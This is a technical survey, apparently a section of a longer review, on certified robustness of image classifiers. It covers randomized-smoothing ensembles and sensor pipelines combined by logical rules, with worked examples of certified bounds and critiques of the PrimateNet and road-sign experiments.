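| ImageNet, noisy images | 37.8 → 38.4 | 32.6 → 34.4 | 26.0 → 29.8 | 19.4 → 23.2 |
| ImageNet, consistency | 39.8 → 40.2 | 35.0 → 37.2 | 29.4 → 34.0 | 24.4 → 28.6 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 38.6 → 36.0 | 33.8 → 34.0 | 29.8 → 30.0 | 25.6 → 27.6 |

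On CIFAR-10 the gains are largest for plain training on noisy images. Consistency and adversarial training already make a single network's votes agree more often, so averaging has less disagreement to reduce. The abstract reports a 5% to 21% improvement in average certified radius, but for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 1.00 it was only 1.3%. Weak members can also lower an ensemble's score. Three ImageNet networks were adversarially trained against attacks of different sizes, and at radius 0.5 their ensemble scored below its best member.

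The measured gains level off too. With small CIFAR-10 networks trained on noisy images at σ = 0.25, the average certified radius was 0.434 for one network, 0.486 for three, 0.500 for five, 0.510 for ten and 0.517 for 50. Three networks gave 63% of the gain from 50, five gave 80% and ten gave 92%. The variance formula predicts that they give 68%, 82% and 92% of the variance reduction from 50. The radius isn't proportional to the variance, so the close match is partly luck.

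Computation grows in proportion to the number of networks. Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images took 4.1 hours with one network and 41 hours with ten. On ImageNet, certification took 8.75 hours with one network and 26 hours with three, using two graphics cards. Training each consistency-trained ImageNet network took 85 hours on four graphics cards.

Given the same computation, a single network usually still certifies fewer images than an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, one network trained on noisy images certified 22.4% of images at radius 1 using a million noisy copies per image, while an ensemble of ten networks certified 29.8% using 100,000 copies. The single network does better at radii too large for the ensemble to certify with its smaller number of copies. At radius 2, one consistency-trained network with a million copies certified 14.6% of images, and the ensemble with 100,000 copies certified none.

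Horváth and colleagues reduce the computation an ensemble needs in two ways when the target radius is known in advance. They stop sampling early when the answer is clear, and they skip the remaining networks on any noisy copy where the first few agree. In their CIFAR-10 tests, ten networks with both shortcuts took less time than one network with the standard procedure. But early stopping also works for single networks, where it reduced sampling by up to 33-fold. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) tries to reduce computation by using one network with several output heads instead of separate networks.

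### Diverse gradients and large confidence margins

*On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) sets out what a robust ensemble requires. Its conditions concern the gap between the true class's score and a rival's, called the confidence margin, and the gradient of that gap. Some of the researchers also belong to the group that proposed adding rules.

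Let m be the average gap over the networks, g the length of their average gradient, and β a limit on how fast each score's gradient can change. Over a distance r, the slope can reduce the gap by at most gr and the curvature by at most βr². An equally weighted ensemble that labels the image correctly is therefore robust up to radius r if, for every rival,

g ≤ m/r − βr,

and it can be robust only if

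g ≤ m/r + βr.

Large gaps help directly, and diverse gradients help because they partly cancel in the average. If two networks have gradients of equal length at right angles, the average is 0.71 times as long as either one. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the average is zero.

The abstract describes diverse gradients and large margins as "sufficient and necessary". But the theorem limits only the length of the average gradient, and identical networks with small gradients also satisfy that limit. The sufficient and necessary conditions also coincide only when β is zero. For networks whose scores are averaged over Gaussian noise, Yang, Li and colleagues prove that β is at most 2/σ². With β at that bound, the sufficient condition fails at every radius above 0.71σ, because the gap can't exceed 1. The necessary condition always holds above 0.4σ, because the gradient of such a gap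 is never longer than about 0.8/σ. Above 0.71σ, the theorem therefore can't establish or rule out robustness, and the evidence has to come from experiments.

The training method tested in those experiments adds two penalties for each pair of networks that both label a noisy copy correctly. The first penalty is the length of the sum of the two networks' gap gradients, and the second falls as their gaps widen. The certificates come from ordinary smoothing of the whole ensemble. This table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

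| Training | Networks | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 2.0 | ImageNet, 0 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 1 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 7.3 | 57.2 | 37.0 | 19.6 |
| Noisy images | 3 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 8.9 | 58.2 | 38.6 | 21.6 |
| Noisy images with penalties | 3 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 16.4 | 52.2 | 41.8 | 24.2 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 15.7 | 54.6 | 43.8 | 27.0 |
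| Adversarial | 3 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 16.0 | 55.2 | 44.4 | 28.2 |
| Adversarial with penalties | 3 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 20.3 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 30.4 |

On CIFAR-10, a plain ensemble of three networks trained on noisy images raised certified accuracy by about six points at radii 0.5 and 1. Yang, Li and colleagues call the gain from a plain ensemble negligible, usually under two points, which fits most of their ImageNet figures but not this CIFAR-10 result. The penalties add more at large radii, and at radius 2 on CIFAR-10 they nearly double the plain ensemble's 8.9%. On ImageNet, they add two or three points at radius 2 but lower accuracy on unattacked images by more than five points.

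It is unclear how much of this comes from diversity. When the group tested the penalties separately on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, both helped, and the gradient penalty mattered more at large radii. But that penalty also encourages shallow gradients in each network, which would make a single network more robust too. The main comparison doesn't include a single network trained for shallow gradients and wide gaps in the same way.

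### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) trains five networks at slightly different noise levels, each learning from another network's scores instead of the bare labels. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, its best version certified 51% of images at radius 0.5. A single network certified 37%, and SWEEN, the weighted ensemble from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, certified 46%. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, CEAR certified 17% at the same radius and noise level, while the single network and SWEEN each certified 9%. Running the five networks took about five times as long as running one.

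The single-network baseline is weak, however. Horváth and colleagues measured 45.6% for a single network with the same architecture, noise level and type of training, and 55.4% for an ensemble of ten. At radius 1, the best of the new ensembles certified 25% of CIFAR-10 images, well below the 39.5% that an ensemble of three networks reached in 2021. One entry, 5% at a radius of 4σ, also looks like an error, because every other entry at that radius is zero, even for MNIST networks that certify up to 93% at 3σ.

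Other recent work combines models without averaging separate networks. Sun, Mao and Vechev note that their noise chooser can also route each image to one of several existing smoothed classifiers. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, study a vote among randomly altered copies of one network and improve it by regularizing the network's weights.

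*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (May 2026) still uses the 2021 ensembles as baselines, listing their certified accuracy on ImageNet as about 44.5% at radius 1 and about 30% at radius 2. It reports that a classifier built on a pretrained network's features is competitive with them on ImageNet and better on CIFAR-10. Pretraining and denoising have since raised the best single classifiers above these ensembles, to about 52% and 33% at the same ImageNet radii. Averaging might still improve these methods. When Horváth and colleagues put four different denoisers in front of one ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and averaged the results, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 36.8% to 45.8%.

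### The same question or different ones

Every member of an ensemble performs the same task, such as classifying road signs. In a pipeline with rules, one sensor may perform that task while others detect attributes, such as whether the border is octagonal or whether the sign is red. These attribute sensors need labels that an ordinary training set doesn't contain. If the class determines the attribute, a table of classes and attributes can supply the labels. Otherwise someone has to label each image.

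Attribute questions can also be easier under noise. A sensor for octagonal borders doesn't have to distinguish a speed-limit sign from a no-entry sign, since both are round. Its errors may be less correlated with the main classifier's than those of another network trained on the same classes. But all the sensors receive the same altered image, so one attack can cause errors in several of them.

Comparing a pipeline with an ensemble tests whether the pipeline's advantage comes only from having more networks. A fair test gives both the same architecture, training method, noise level, number of noisy copies and statistical confidence. Once the ensemble has about ten networks, their training matters more than their exact number, because further members add little. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2, three adversarially trained networks reach 16.0% certified accuracy without the diversity penalties and 20.3%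 with them, so a pipeline that scored 18% would beat only the ensemble trained without them.

Even if the pipeline wins a fair comparison, its advantage could come from the extra labels rather than the rules. Researchers could check this by replacing the rules with a classifier trained on the same sensor outputs, or by keeping the sensors and scrambling the rules. Training the ensemble's members to predict both the class and the attributes would show how much the labels help on their own.

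The certification method can also affect the result. Suppose three networks each give the true class a probability of 0.84, as in the worked example. Certifying each network separately and then averaging the worst-case probabilities gives a radius of σ, the same as for one network. Smoothing the averaged network as a whole gives 1.22σ, because the networks' errors on a noisy copy can cancel before that copy's prediction is counted. Yang, Zhao and colleagues' pipeline certifies each sensor first, so a comparison with an ensemble smoothed as a whole reflects differences in both the models and the certification method.

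## Theory of the combination: how logical rules change the certified bounds

Unlike an ensemble, a pipeline gives less weight to combinations of answers that break its rules. Whether a rule helps to certify the true class depends on the rule's direction and on how far an attack can shift each sensor's output.

### How the pipeline computes a probability

In Yang and colleagues' pipeline, each sensor returns the probability that one statement is true. The reasoning component is a Markov logic network with one variable per sensor, equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An assignment gives every variable a value, so n variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments. Each assignment gets the score

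exp(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + total weight of the rules it satisfies).

Here xᵢ is the variable for sensor i and wᵢ is log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the sensor's probability. This quantity is the log-odds. It is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about −2.2 at 0.1. The pipeline's output for a statement such as "this is a stop sign" is then

Z₁/Z₂,

where Z₂ is the sum of the scores of all assignments and Z₁ is the sum for those in which the statement is true.

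With no rules, the pipeline's output for the stop sign equals the stop-sign sensor's probability, p. Every other sensor contributes the same factor, 1 + pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), to both Z₁ and Z₂, so these factors cancel in the ratio. The stop-sign sensor contributes p/(1 − p) to Z₁ and 1 + p/(1 − p) to Z₂, so Z₁/Z₂ = p. Any difference between the pipeline's output and a sensor's probability therefore comes from the rules.

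An assignment that breaks a rule of weight 2 scores e² ≈ 7.4 times lower than if it satisfied the rule. As the weight grows, assignments that break the rule affect the output less and less, and the rule approaches a hard constraint. Yang and colleagues choose the weights in advance, though standard methods can learn them from data.

### Two sensors and two rules

Suppose an attack can lower the stop-sign sensor's probability to 0.45 and the octagon sensor's to 0.90. Before any rule applies, each assignment's probability is the product of the sensor probabilities.

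| Stop sign | Octagon | Share |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.405 |
| yes | no | 0.045 |
| no | yes | 0.495 |
| no | no | 0.055 |

The hard rule "stop sign implies octagon" removes the second row. The remaining shares add up to 0.955, so the stop-sign probability is 0.405/0.955, or 0.42. The reverse rule, "octagon implies stop sign", removes the third row instead and gives 0.450/0.505, or 0.89. With both rules, only the first and last rows remain, and the probability is 0.405/0.460, or 0.88. If both rules had a weight of 2 instead of being hard, the probability would be 0.77.

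The next table repeats the calculation for two other pairs of lower bounds. In every case, the output rises with either sensor's value, so the lower bounds give the worst case.

| Rules | Stop 0.45, octagon 0.90 | Both 0.70 | Both 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Stop sign implies octagon | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Octagon implies stop sign | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

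With both rules, the log-odds of the two sensors add, so when both worst-case bounds are on the same side of 0.5, the combined bound is further from 0.5 than either. Two sensors at 0.70 give 0.84, but two at 0.45 give 0.40, which is worse than either sensor alone.

The rule "octagon implies stop sign" gives 0.60 in the last column although both sensors are below 0.5. The rule is biased towards stop signs because the only assignment it removes is an octagon without a stop sign. It therefore gives 0.67 even when both sensors are at 0.5 and carry no information. This bias makes real stop signs easier to certify, but makes it harder to certify that another sign is not a stop sign. The rule is also true only where stop signs are the only octagonal signs.

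### Rules that lower rival classes

A rule that a class implies an attribute never raises the probability of that class. For example, the rule that a stop sign must be an octagon removes only assignments that contain a stop sign without an octagon. The probability of "stop sign" also can't rise under any set of rules in which "stop sign" appears only in statements of the form "a stop sign can't occur together with this".

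Such rules help by lowering the scores of rival classes. Suppose an attack lowers the stop-sign sensor to 0.45 and raises the yield-sign sensor to 0.55, but leaves the octagon sensor at 0.90 and the triangle sensor at 0.10. Because a yield sign is triangular, the low triangle reading lowers the score for the yield sign.

| Hard rules, added one after another | Stop sign | Yield sign | Margin under attack |
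|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Each class implies its shape | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| A sign can't have both shapes | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Exactly one of the two classes is true | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

After the first two steps, the true class, "stop sign", has a clear lead, although its probability has fallen. Only the last rule raises that probability. It requires the sign to be either a stop sign or a yield sign, so evidence against "yield sign" becomes evidence for "stop sign".

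On road signs, Yang and colleagues count an image as certified when the lower bound for the true class is above 0.5. They list two kinds of rule for this task. Under indication rules, a class implies its attributes, while exclusion rules prevent two attributes of the same type, such as two shapes, from both being present. With a separate yes-or-no sensor for each class, these rules alone can't bring a class above 0.5 if its sensor is below 0.5. A gain on this measure requires another constraint, such as exactly one class being true. Yang and colleagues represent a multi-class classifier as a group of sensors, which could supply this constraint.

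The rules don't help distinguish the true class from a rival with the same attributes. Yang and colleagues give the example of construction and yield signs, both triangular. If an attack fully fools the construction-sign sensor, the pipeline may be unable to tell the two apart, because the triangle sensor contributes the same factor to both classes and the factor cancels when they are compared. The same happens with gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees in PrimateNet, where the rules identify all three as great apes.

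### Larger margins without larger radii

With both rules in the two-sensor example, the pipeline favours "stop sign" when the two lower bounds add up to more than 1. Let R₁ and R₂ be the certified radii of the two sensors, smoothed with the same noise level σ. Under an attack of size C, the lower bounds are Φ((R₁ − C)/σ) and Φ((R₂ − C)/σ). Their sum is above 1 exactly when (R₁ − C) + (R₂ − C) is positive, so the pipeline's certified radius is

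R = (R₁ + R₂)/2.

A robust octagon sensor can therefore compensate for a fragile stop-sign sensor, but the combined radius is never larger than that of the better sensor. The same limit holds for more than two sensors linked in this way, because once the attack exceeds every sensor's radius, all the worst-case log-odds are negative, and so is their sum. A one-way rule such as "octagon implies stop sign" can exceed this limit, but only because it is biased toward "stop sign". With two equal sensors, it adds 0.30σ to the certified radius of a real stop sign and subtracts 0.30σ from the radius within which another sign is certified not to be a stop sign.

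Logical rules can increase the margin much more than the radius. Under an attack of 2σ, a single sensor at 0.99 has a margin of 0.26. Two such sensors linked by both rules have a margin of 0.48, and ten have a margin of 0.99. In all three cases, the margin reaches zero at 2.33σ. Beyond that point, linking sensors lowers the margin. At 2.5σ, it is −0.14 for one sensor and −0.27 for two.

The margin would still rise from 0.26 to 0.48 if the second sensor were an exact copy of the first, because the pipeline adds the copy's log-odds even though the copy adds no information. A large margin under attack is therefore weak evidence that rules have made a system harder to fool, unless the certified radius has grown too. This caveat applies to Yang and colleagues' high-confidence claim, which is about margins.

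### From sensor bounds to a bound on the output

Randomized smoothing gives an interval for each sensor's probability under attack. Yang and colleagues then look for the lowest and highest output over all combinations of sensor probabilities in those intervals.

In the two-sensor example, the worst combination is obvious. With many rules it may not be, because raising one sensor's value can raise or lower the output depending on the values of the others. The logarithm of the output is ln Z₁ − ln Z₂. Bounding the two terms separately is easier than bounding their difference, but it makes the certificate much weaker. The same sensor values enter both sums, and separate bounds would let the attacker use one set of values in Z₁ and another in Z₂.

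Lemma 4.1 in their paper corrects for this with Lagrange multipliers, one number λᵢ per sensor. Let ε̃ᵢ be the change in sensor i's log-odds used in Z₁, and ε̃ᵢ′ the change used in Z₂. The method adds λᵢ(ε̃ᵢ − ε̃ᵢ′) for each sensor before it bounds the two terms separately. In a real attack the two changes are equal, so these additions are zero and the bound stays valid for any choice of multipliers. Well-chosen multipliers tighten the bound by penalizing combinations in which the two changes differ.

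Two properties make the separate bounds easy to compute:

- **Monotonicity.** In each assignment, the change in sensor i's log-odds has the coefficient xᵢ + λᵢ. Since xᵢ is 0 or 1, this is never negative when λᵢ is at least 0, and never positive when λᵢ is at most −1. In both ranges, the highest and lowest values lie at the ends of the sensor's interval.
- **Convexity.** The logarithm of each sum, with the added terms, is convex in the change in log-odds, so it curves upwards. For multipliers between −1 and 0, the highest value still lies at an end of the interval, but the lowest may lie inside it.

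Yang and colleagues' algorithm tries multipliers in the two monotone ranges, by grid or random search, and keeps the best bound. Within those ranges, moving λᵢ above 0 or below −1 only weakens the bound, so 0 and −1 are the only values worth trying for each sensor.

The choice of multiplier can greatly change the certified bound. In the "octagon implies stop sign" example, suppose the attack has size σ and the octagon sensor outputs 0.989 on the clean image. The attack can move this output anywhere from 0.90 to 0.9995. If the stop-sign sensor's lower bound is 0.45, the exact worst-case output is 0.89. When the stop-sign sensor's multiplier is −1, a multiplier of 0 for the octagon sensor certifies only 0.005, and −1 certifies 0.80. A multiplier of about −0.96 would certify 0.87, but the algorithm doesn't search that range.

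In a small pipeline, checking every combination of interval ends avoids this loss. With the other sensors held fixed, the output is a ratio of two linear functions of one sensor's odds, so it either only rises or only falls as those odds increase. The output's minimum and maximum therefore occur when every sensor is at one end of its interval. The number of combinations doubles with each added sensor, from four for two sensors to about 33.5 million for 25.

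### One perturbation for all the sensors

Even an exact search over the intervals gives a conservative certificate, because it covers combinations of sensor values that no single altered image could produce. It treats the attacker as if they could choose a different perturbation for each sensor, but the perturbation that lowers the stop-sign sensor most may leave the octagon sensor unchanged or even raise it.

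Suppose both sensors have flat boundaries, as in the worst case of the smoothing proof, and their most damaging directions are at right angles. The attacker then has to divide the perturbation between them, as in Xia and colleagues' method with two halves of an image. The true radius with both rules is therefore (R₁ + R₂)/√2, 41% larger than the certified one. If the directions are opposite, every change that lowers one sensor raises the other by the same amount on the Φ⁻¹ scale, and no attack changes the answer. Ordinary smoothing certificates contain no information about these directions, so they can't establish either gain.

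Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, study the same problem for models that return many labels from one input, such as a label for every pixel. They show that knowing the input is shared doesn't help if each certificate consists only of a radius. A change longer than an output's radius lies outside that output's certified region, so a single long enough change can lie outside all the regions at once.

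A stronger joint certificate must account for which parts of the input each output depends on. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) does this for graph neural networks, whose predictions depend only on nearby nodes. Schuchardt and colleagues extend the idea to outputs that depend on the whole input but more on some parts than others. For each output, they add little noise to the important regions and more noise elsewhere. The certificate then has a separate weight for each region, and an attacker trying to change several outputs must divide the perturbation budget among the regions important to those outputs.

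A road-sign pipeline might benefit from logical rules that combine sensors relying on different pixels. A sensor for the digits on a speed-limit sign depends mainly on the centre of the image, and one for the shape of the border depends mainly on the edge. Combining sensors for the border's shape and colour would help less, because both depend on the same pixels.

Smoothing the whole pipeline also keeps a single perturbation in the proof. The system runs all the sensors and the reasoning on each noisy copy of the input and counts the final answer as one vote. The ordinary radius formula and its limits then apply, as they do for ensembles.

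### Why certifying the reasoning is hard

The methods so far assume that the system can compute Z₁ and Z₂. In general this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. No known algorithm does this counting in time polynomial in the formula's size. Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is no easier, by showing how to use a robustness checker to do this counting.

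Let A₁ be the total score of the assignments in which the queried statement is true, and A₀ the total for the others. The proof adds one adjustable weight β to the statement, which changes its probability to

e^β A₁/(A₀ + e^β A₁).

As β increases, the output follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The curve is steepest at β = ln(A₀/A₁), where it equals one half. A robustness checker can determine whether a small change in β could alter the output by δ or more. Running the checker with different values of δ measures the steepness at a given β, and repeating this at different values of β finds the steepest point. This gives the ratio A₀/A₁, and therefore the original probability, to any chosen relative accuracy. The number of checks grows at most with the inverse square of the allowed error.

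A fast robustness checker for every Markov logic network would therefore also be a fast method of counting. This worst-case result about arbitrary rules doesn't rule out fast certification for a small or simple set of rules. Yang and colleagues report 5.39 seconds per image for their 25 road-sign sensors.

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* that, for systems that return the probability that a logical formula holds, a yes-or-no version of robustness verification is NP^PP-complete. The name reflects a search over the combinations of interval ends, of which there are 2ⁿ in the worst case, and a sum for each combination over the assignments that satisfy the formula.

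The preprint *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (2025) describes how to reduce both. The first step compiles the formula once into a circuit of only additions, subtractions and multiplications. Compilation can be very slow, but afterwards each sum takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. Finding the exact bounds is still NP-hard, so the second step replaces the search with interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper bound through every operation in the neural networks and the circuit. The resulting bounds are valid but can be too wide, because the method lets a sensor that appears in several places in the circuit take a different value in each.

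The loss was small in the main test, where the system reads several handwritten digits and returns a probability for each possible sum. For five digits and changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, an exact search through the reasoning certified 78.31% of examples, and interval arithmetic certified 76.67%. For changes of up to 0.01, the exact search couldn't finish a single five-digit example in 72 hours.

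These systems need one sum for each output, while Yang and colleagues' pipeline divides one sum by another. Bounding the two sums separately with interval arithmetic would have the same defect as using a multiplier of 0, which reduced 0.89 to 0.005 in the example above. *COLEP* (2024) also uses circuits to bound the output of a reasoning component. *DPNL* (2026) reports a method that makes exact calculation practical for a substantially wider range of problems.

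### When rules raise accuracy

The certificates apply to one image at a time. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, ask when rules raise average accuracy over a mixture of clean and attacked images. They start from a main model for the class and add two kinds of auxiliary model:

- **Permissive models** detect something sufficient for the class, as in "octagon implies stop sign".
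- **Preventative models** detect something necessary for the class, as in "stop sign implies octagon".

Each auxiliary model has a truth rate α and a false rate ε. For a permissive octagon detector, α is the share of stop signs on which it reports an octagon, and ε is the share of other signs on which it reports one. For a preventative detector, α is the share of other signs on which it reports no octagon, and ε is the share of stop signs on which it misses the octagon. Permissive models therefore help recognize the class, and preventative models help reject it, as in the worked example.

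The final answer is a weighted vote, in which an auxiliary model gets a large weight if attacks barely affect it. The best weight for an auxiliary model is at least log[α(1 − ε)/((1 − α)ε)], where α is its lowest truth rate and ε its highest false rate over clean and attacked images. This bound is 2.8 for a model with rates of 0.8 and 0.2, but only 0.4 if an attack can move them to 0.5 and 0.4.

Their simplest result takes a main model that is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones. There are n permissive and n preventative models, all with the same α and ε on clean and attacked images, and the two classes are equally common. If α is above ε, the pipeline's average accuracy is at least

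1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²).

With rates of 0.8 and 0.2, five models of each kind guarantee an accuracy of 97%. As n grows, the guarantee approaches 100%.

A second theorem gives a sufficient condition for the pipeline to beat its main model. The more accurate the main model, the more auxiliary models the condition requires. In one of Gürel and colleagues' experiments, the main model classifies all clean stop signs correctly but only 5% of the physically altered ones. With auxiliary rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the condition requires 11 auxiliary models of each kind. If the main model were right on 90% of attacked images, the condition would require 33. The pipeline may still beat the main model with fewer, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

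### Independent sensors and a shared image

Both theorems assume that the models' errors are independent given the true class and whether the image has been attacked. They also assume that the main model errs equally often on both classes. Independence is hard to defend for a pipeline, because every sensor receives the same altered image.

Suppose three sensors are each right on 80% of attacked images, and the pipeline follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the pipeline is right on 89.6% of the images. If they all fail on the same images, it is right on 80%. If exactly two sensors fail whenever any sensor does, it is right on only 70%. If no two ever fail together, it is always right. The individual rates are the same in all four cases. An attacker who knows the pipeline would look for a perturbation that fools two sensors at once.

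Gürel and colleagues' white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's internal workings, target only the main model. Under these attacks, the auxiliary models may fail rarely and for unrelated reasons, which makes independence more plausible. Some of their black-box attacks use an imitation of the whole pipeline. But a certificate has to cover attacks on all the sensors together. Certifying each sensor would give a lower bound on its accuracy under any attack of a given size, but it wouldn't show how often several sensors fail on the same image. Sensors based on different techniques, such as the traditional edge detectors that Gürel and colleagues suggest, might share fewer weaknesses.

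Yang and colleagues' certificate doesn't assume that the sensors' errors are independent, because it bounds the pipeline's output for every combination of sensor values in the intervals. But the pipeline still adds the sensors' log-odds as if they were separate evidence, so when two sensors respond to the same feature of the image, the output overstates how likely the class is, although the certificate remains valid.

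They also assume independence when they divide the allowed failure probability among the sensors. They allot each of n sensors 1 − (1 − 0.001)^(1/n), which is exact for independent errors, but for 25 sensors this differs from the safe value of 0.001/n by only about 0.05%.

Researchers in neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning, disagree about a related assumption, that the statements a network predicts are independent given the image. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, criticize networks that make this assumption and predict a separate probability for each statement. Their example is a traffic light that can't be red and green at once. If training rewards a network only for obeying this rule, the network can satisfy it fully only by giving one of the two lights a probability of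 zero, even when the image doesn't show which is on. They prove that this bias towards overconfidence applies to logical constraints in general.

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) replies that the result depends on a non-standard training objective that leaves out negative examples, and so doesn't apply directly to standard methods. The dispute concerns networks that learn from the rules, whereas Yang and colleagues train each sensor on its own labels and add the rules afterwards. Their reasoning component can also express the uncertainty in the traffic-light example. If the red and green sensors both output 0.99 and a hard rule excludes both lights being on, the component gives each light a probability of just under one half.

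The reasoning component still receives only one number from each sensor, and these numbers don't show how the sensors' uncertainties are related. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) explains that independent predictions can represent the truth when the image fully determines every statement, but may fail when part of the view is blocked. For example, if a sticker covers half of a road sign, the sign's class and border shape may both be uncertain for the same reason, but the pipeline would still count the two sensors' outputs as separate evidence.

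## Experiments that certify each sensor first, then the reasoning

Yang and colleagues tested their pipeline on primate photographs, road signs, images of words and stock news. They also used two standard image sets, for which they invented attributes at random. The gains were largest on the primate photographs.

### Primates, with some of the sensors attacked

PrimateNet has 18 primate classes and seven parent groups, such as the great apes. The pipeline has one sensor for each class and one for each group, 25 in all. Hierarchy rules link a class to its groups, as in "a gorilla is a great ape", and exclusion rules prevent two incompatible labels from both being true.

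Each test sets the size of the attack and also the share of sensors it reaches, from 10% to 50%. With σ = 0.12 and an attack of size 0.12, these are the shares of images for which the pipeline's answer is certified to be correct:

| Sensors attacked | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 57% |
| 50% | 62% | 57% |

The gain is 31 percentage points when the attack reaches two or three sensors, and five points when it reaches about half of them.

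These figures are not certified accuracies in the usual sense. A result with 10% of the sensors attacked assumes that the other 90% return exactly what they would on the clean image. That could be realistic if the sensors used separate cameras and the attacker had access to only a few. But all 25 sensors receive the same image, so changing it changes every sensor's input, and a limit on the size of the change doesn't guarantee that 90% of the sensors return the same output.

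The 62% figure is the closer of the two to an ordinary certificate, but it still assumes that half the sensors are not attacked. If the score kept falling at the same rate as between 10% and 50%, it would drop below the baseline once the attack reached about 58% of the sensors. This is a crude estimate from two points, and the real curve could level off.

The strength of a certificate also depends on who picks the attacked sensors. A certificate for one particular choice is much weaker than one for every choice of the same size. There are 300 ways to choose two sensors out of 25 and about 5.2 million ways to choose twelve.

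### What the baseline measures

The score without rules stays near 57% no matter how many sensors the attack reaches, which is odd because an attack on more sensors should be stronger.

The baseline may always be fully attacked, which would explain why its score doesn't change. The comparison at 10% would then be between a model under full attack and a pipeline with nine tenths of its sensors unattacked. Much of the 31-point gain could come from that difference.

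Alternatively, the same share of sensors might be attacked in both systems. If the attack picks sensors at random, it reaches the true class's sensor five times as often at 50% as at 10%. For the score to move by less than one point, reaching that sensor could lower accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The attack would then barely affect the baseline, and nearly all of the baseline's failures would be ordinary mistakes on clean images. The rules would mainly be correcting those mistakes, which is useful but isn't a gain in robustness.

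The scoring rule could produce many such mistakes. Suppose an image counts as correct only if all 18 class sensors give the right yes-or-no answer. If each sensor is right on 97% of images and their errors are independent, all 18 would be right on only 58%. A single classifier only has to give the true class the highest of 18 scores, which is a less strict requirement.

The 57% also looks low beside the single classifiers described earlier. Zargarbashi and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored about the same at a slightly larger radius, with a thousand classes instead of 18. The comparison is loose, since primates look more alike than most ImageNet classes and the noise levels differ. Still, a single 18-class network trained on the same photographs would be a more convincing baseline.

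### Certified but wrong

At σ = 0.25, with an attack of size 0.25 that reaches 10% of the sensors, the pipeline certifies that its answer stays the same on 95% of the images and certifies a correct answer on 85%. The other 10% of images therefore have certificates for wrong answers, and these make up about 10.5% of all certificates. The pipeline's accuracy on unattacked images must be between 85% and 90%, because its answers on the 5% of images without certificates could be right or wrong.

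Rules can strengthen a wrong answer when the confused classes belong to the same groups. For example, given a photograph of a gorilla, the gorilla sensor might return 0.60, the chimpanzee sensor 0.90 and the ape sensor 0.95. Without rules, "chimpanzee" leads "gorilla" by 0.30. Adding three hard rules (gorillas are apes, chimpanzees are apes, and no animal is both) changes the pipeline's output to 0.78 for "chimpanzee" and 0.13 for "gorilla", widening the wrong answer's lead to 0.65.

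The ape sensor can't correct the mistake because it supports both classes equally. If the attack reaches 10% of the sensors at random, it misses both class sensors about 81% of the time, which leaves the two classes in the same order. Anyone using the pipeline would then have a certificate for "chimpanzee" and no sign that the class was wrong.

### The margins behind the high-confidence claim

The high-confidence claim is based on histograms of the PrimateNet images' margins under attacks of size σ and 2σ. A margin near 1 means that the true class scores far above every other class even in the worst case.

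The margins depend heavily on which sensors the attack reaches. In one example, four sensors score a photograph of a gorilla, and their clean outputs are 0.90 for "gorilla", 0.10 for "macaque", 0.99 for "ape" and 0.01 for "monkey". The rules are that a gorilla is an ape, a macaque is a monkey, and no animal is both an ape and a monkey. The table gives the margin of "gorilla" over "macaque".

| Attack size | No rules, both class sensors attacked | Rules, both class sensors attacked | Rules, all four sensors attacked |
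|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2σ | −0.53 | 0.23 | −0.24 |

Under an attack of size σ, the rules nearly triple the margin, and attacking the group sensors as well makes little difference. At 2σ, the pipeline certifies "gorilla" if the attack reaches only the two class sensors, even though it completely reverses them, but loses the certificate if the attack reaches all four sensors.

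The claim is therefore better supported for attacks of size σ, but it is also less remarkable there, because a single classifier can more easily have a positive margin. At 2σ, a large margin in the histogram may depend on sensors that the attacker was not allowed to perturb.

### One kind of rule without the other

Yang and colleagues also ran PrimateNet with only one kind of rule at a time. When the attack reached half the sensors, these two pipelines certified 49% and 43% of the images, compared with 57% for the pipeline with no rules. In the main experiment, the pipeline with both kinds of rules certified 62%.

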